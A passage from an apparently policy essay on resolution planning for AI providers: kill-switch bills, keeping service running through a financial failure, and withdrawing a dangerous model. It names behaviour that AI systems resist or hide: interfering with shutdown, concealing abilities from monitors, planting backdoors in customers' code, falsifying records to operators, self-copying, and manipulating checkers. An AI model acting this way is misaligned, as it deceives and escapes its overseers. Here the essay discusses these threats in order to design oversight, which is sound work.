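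The most useful division of an AI provider would separate serving existing models from training new ones, because customers need only the first in the short term. A subsidiary could hold the customer contracts and a copy of the model weights, employ the engineers who run the service, and have enough computing power to keep it running. The parent company would hold the debt and the training contracts. The authorities could then let the parent fail while the subsidiary stayed open, as the FDIC plans to do with a global bank.

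American bankruptcy law already has something like the stay on contract terminations. A supplier generally can't end a contract just because its customer has filed for bankruptcy, though it can still refuse to work unpaid. In a safety failure, the law would instead have to free the provider from its promises of uninterrupted service, so that fear of lawsuits doesn't delay a shutdown.

### The kill-switch bills

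The Commerce Department relied on export-control law when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in *Lawfare* that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal standard for using it. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that differ on who should decide.

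A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to shut the system down, cut off all its users, or suspend a single account or pattern of use.

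The Secretary could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
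- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Three of the four could happen before anyone gets hurt, so they are better triggers than a count of disasters. But the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. If testers found that a model would sabotage its own shutdown, the Secretary could not use the emergency power until the model did so in ordinary use. The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu, 2026) describes a broader power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

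The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but this would not suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day in fines. Anthropic's revenue at the end of October was about $220 million a day, so the fine alone might not make a company of that size comply. The Attorney General could also take the company to court.

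The bill contains much less about what happens to users. After an order, the company must preserve the model weights and tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The Secretary would not have to require this, so a hospital that depends on the model might receive only a notice.

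Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to the companies. Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis", and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for controlling AI agents. All these bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them.

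A company can act faster than a government department and knows more about its own model. But a shutdown would reduce its revenue, while other people would bear most of the harm from delay. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial. This is a reason to give an outside authority the final decision while letting the company act sooner if it wants to. On Paul's question, doctors would need a fallback more than their own switch, because the developer could turn off the model under either bill.

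Some critics reject the whole approach. In the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen compare the scenarios behind the House bill to science fiction, which they think makes for bad policy. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain more specifically that lawmakers have left it unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it is justified. The House bill clearly specifies who can order one and partly specifies when, but it leaves the Secretary to work out what to shut off during the emergency.

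Stopping an incident could take time. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that officials would have to find the source of the incident, choose the least disruptive step that would stop it, and know who controlled that step, how to reach them and how to check that it had worked. A resolution plan can list the names, phone numbers and methods of checking in advance, though it can't predict the source of an incident.

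Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide on a shutdown and neglecting how to carry it out. They studied the last resort, cutting off a data centre's electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. Even if officials could, backup power might keep the machines running, as it did twice recently when data centres lost their grid connection.

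### When the money runs out

Calder, a hypothetical AI provider, has revenue of $2.5 billion a month and spends $3.2 billion: $1.3 billion on computing to serve customers, $1.2 billion on computing to train new models, $0.4 billion on staff and other costs, and $0.3 billion on interest. It is losing $0.7 billion a month, and investors will not put in any more money.

A temporary operator would stop training and stop paying interest. What happens next depends on how many customers stay.

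| Billions of dollars a month | Revenue | Computing to serve customers | Staff and other costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers stay | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Customers worth 30% of revenue leave | 1.75 | 1.3 | 0.4 | +0.05 |
| Customers worth half of revenue leave | 1.25 | 1.3 | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| The same, and the operator gives up half the computing | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

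Calder can't cover its costs, but most of its losses come from training and debt, so its service can pay for itself. That would not be true of every provider. New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal for turning failed AI companies and banks into public utilities, says that OpenAI loses money almost every time someone uses ChatGPT. The operator of such a company would immediately have to raise prices or drop its free users.

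*Funding* determines when the company must hand over control. If a sale took almost 13 months, as Bulb's did, and Calder lost half its revenue, the operator would need about $5.9 billion. Calder would have to hand over control while it still had that much, which at its current rate of loss would be more than eight months before its cash ran out. Its directors would not want to do this, since a successful new model might save the company in that time. An outside trustee could hold the money to stop the directors from spending it on another training run.

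New Consensus would raise the money from the industry through a tax on advanced chips and large training runs, and through premiums that rise with each company's risk. This would work for one failure, but if several providers failed together, the fund might run out just when the survivors could least afford to refill it, and the government would have to lend.

*Computing contracts* need attention before a failure because a bankrupt American company generally has to keep or drop each contract whole. If one contract covers both Calder's training and its customer service, the operator can't drop only the expensive half. Separate contracts would solve this, but the supplier would still lose $1.2 billion a month of business, and the plan would do nothing to protect the supplier.

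*Staff* may leave faster than customers. Suppose 300 engineers know how to keep the service running. Competitors will call them on the first weekend, when the engineers' shares in Calder have become worthless. Bonuses of $2 million each for staying a year would cost $600 million, about a quarter of one month's revenue. New Consensus would forbid mass layoffs, but people could still resign. It would allow pay comparable to private companies', but with a cap and no share options, which could make the best engineers harder to keep.

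*The model weights* are files, so a thief or a departing employee could copy them and leave Calder's copy untouched. On the first day, the operator would have to cut the number of people with access and check every place where the weights are stored. New Consensus fears that a liquidator would sell the weights to the highest bidder, perhaps a foreign rival, and might sell customers' private conversations too. It proposes putting the data in a trust, making any sale subject to a national-security review, and letting the authorities override agreements to destroy the weights when a company becomes insolvent.

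The *temporary operator* could be a new federal agency modelled on the FDIC, as New Consensus proposes, but the agency would probably lack engineers who could run a frontier model at short notice. A cloud company that already hosts Calder's models would have the chips and some of the skills, but it might also be Calder's creditor, shareholder and competitor. The plan could pay the cloud company a fixed fee agreed in advance and bar it from using the weights in its own products.

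Finding a *buyer* is urgent because a model loses value as rivals improve, and the operator is not training a replacement. Another AI company could take over quickly, but customers would then depend on even fewer providers. New Consensus rules out such sales. It would turn a failed laboratory into a public research institute, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, and give academic and non-profit researchers access to its weights. Such an institute would be a reasonable owner if nobody else wanted Calder. But a research institute might not give a hospital the reliable service it had bought, and levies might not cover the $1.2 billion a month that Calder was spending to keep up with rivals.

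New Consensus is also too generous to some lenders. Its formula prices a failed company's equity at the resale value of its equipment plus the value of patents and software that already earn money, minus its debts, with nothing added for expected growth. Suppose Calder has equipment worth $15 billion, proven software worth $20 billion and debts of $60 billion. Its shareholders would rightly get nothing. But the government would also take over the senior debts, which are first in line for repayment. If these came to $40 billion, the government would owe that amount to lenders who could have recovered at most $35 billion from the assets, unless it negotiated the debt down. Future lenders would expect this protection and charge less interest. It would be better to leave all the debt with the old company, as the FDIC would in a bank resolution.

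### When the model is dangerous

Now suppose Calder has plenty of money, but investigators find that its newest model sometimes hides a backdoor for itself when it changes a customer's software. Calder should first stop accepting new uses, then withdraw the model from existing ones in an order based on how much harm each could do and how long the work can wait.

| Use | Danger if it continues | How long the work can wait | Fallback | When the model goes |
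|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that change working software | Very high | A day or more | Programmers | At once |
| Public chatbot | Moderate | Indefinitely | Rival chatbots | At once |
| Office writing and research | Low | Several days | Rival models, or people | Within a day |
| Flagging suspicious payments | Low, if it can't move money | Minutes | A simpler filter and extra staff | When the filter is working, within a day |
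| Checking prescriptions | Low, if a pharmacist decides | Hours | An older model and a second pharmacist | When both are ready, within three days |

Calder can follow this order only if it can tell its customers apart. A provider that doesn't know which accounts belong to hospitals can't close those accounts last, just as Anthropic apparently couldn't separate Fable's foreign users from the rest. Calder could mark the accounts of registered critical users and keep them open when it closed the rest. The House bill would require the power to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, which would suit this well.

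If any running copy might cause a catastrophe, the whole service has to stop immediately. A hospital whose work can wait only four hours therefore needs a fallback it can start within that time, even though the table lists three days for it.

*Spare computing capacity* is less of a problem if the older model is safe, because the chips that ran the new one can run the old one instead. If customers have to move to other companies, ranking the uses greatly reduces the capacity those companies need to have available. If Calder handled 40 percent of all AI requests and rivals took over only the critical tenth of them, the rivals' load would rise by about 7 percent instead of two-thirds. Providers could promise each other this much capacity in advance, as electricity companies do with reserves, and the other customers could wait or pay for whatever was left.

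Moving customers to another provider is harder when rival models share the flaw. If providers handling 80 percent of requests had to withdraw their models, moving only the critical tenth of those requests would raise the remaining providers' load by 40 percent. If no provider had a safe model, customers could turn only to older models and people. Investigators should therefore run the test that exposed the flaw on every likely replacement before moving customers to it.

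If they all fail, officials could let a few critical uses continue under strict limits. A hospital might keep using the model as long as the model could only read records, had no internet connection and left every decision to a pharmacist. This is forbearance limited to a small part of the service, with less opportunity for harm and an end date. It would be unwise if the model might manipulate the people checking it.

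Calder also has to find every running copy. Colgan and colleagues describe a developer that licenses its weights to another firm, which adapts them and runs the resulting agent on rented machines. The developer can't control that agent or shut it down. The agent gives its operator false records, so nobody notices the problem for weeks. Calder's plan should list every licensed copy, and its licences should require customers to stop running their copies when Calder tells them to. Colgan and colleagues admit that even this won't work if the model can copy itself to other machines faster than people can find it.

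One possible safeguard, which Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall, is a chip that runs only while it receives a regular signal from the authorities. If the signal stopped for a minute, the chip would stop working. This would help against a model that ignored instructions, but a fault in the system could also shut down the fallbacks. The system would need a backup, and someone would have to keep sending the signal if the company that normally handled it went bankrupt.

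Investigators will want to keep a dangerous model's weights so they can find out what went wrong. The House bill requires companies to preserve them, and New Consensus would override internal "kill switches" that might delete them. A preservation order should cover only storing the weights, not running the model, because a temporary operator trying to raise money would have a strong reason to turn it back on.

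At Calder, a safety failure could easily become a financial one. If half the company's revenue depended on the withdrawn model, it would soon need the $5.9 billion reserve to keep its older models running. The operator's duty to maintain service would then conflict with the safety order. The law should make the safety order prevail and bind anyone who later buys the company.

### Whether the plans would work

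Governments might not use the plans, just as Swiss officials did not use the bail-in they had prepared for Credit Suisse. In a financial crisis, a president might prefer to arrange a takeover by a large technology company over a weekend. That would be tolerable if Calder's shareholders and lenders still bore their losses. The preparations would also make the takeover easier, because the buyer would know where the weights were, which contracts mattered and which engineers to keep.

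The safety plan depends less on officials' courage, because a hospital with a tested fallback is better off whether officials use the plan, ignore it or never need it. Fallbacks also give officials less reason to avoid withdrawing an AI system. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, emphasises deciding in advance, and told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

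A second worry is that lenders might take a resolution plan as a sign that the government would save the company. A published list of AI providers that must write these plans could reassure investors, as the list of 11 banks did in 1984. The best answer is to guarantee the service but not the debt. The law could allow the reserve to pay for computing and staff but never for old loans, and every bond could state that its holders will lose money before the reserve pays anything. Resolution powers lowered rating agencies' expectations of government support for large banks, but lenders would probably not fully believe that they could lose money until they had seen an AI provider's creditors do so.

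Customers such as banks may also fail to prepare for losing Calder's models if they expect a temporary operator to keep them running. The operator can't help after a safety failure, so registered critical users should have to keep a fallback even if the provider's finances look secure.

The plan would also have to keep up with new models. The largest American banks file living wills every two years, and an AI provider may replace its main model several times in that period. The parts of the plan that change slowly, such as the legal structure, the reserve and the list of critical uses, could follow a bank's timetable. The provider could then file a short supplement with each new model, listing where the model runs, which version would replace it and how that replacement performed in testing. Regulators could make the supplement a condition of release. Hospitals may still need longer to test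 a new model than the provider takes to produce the next one, so the provider would have to keep old versions available for longer than it would like.

Fallbacks also decay when nobody uses them. Software connections break, people forget procedures and experienced staff leave. Users can prevent much of this by continuously giving the fallback a small share of real work. If the fallback costs 20 percent more per task and does 5 percent of the tasks, total costs rise by only 1 percent. This would keep the connections working, but to test whether the fallback could handle everything at once, users would need occasional days without the main model, starting with the least critical work.

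Some fallbacks will be too expensive to maintain, such as a full reserve of planners to replace the military's AI software. The military could instead keep a smaller team for only the most urgent tasks and decide beforehand which plans would have to wait. If even that is too expensive, the military should assume that it may be unable to give up the AI model, and should decide how much to rely on the model before the last experienced planners leave.
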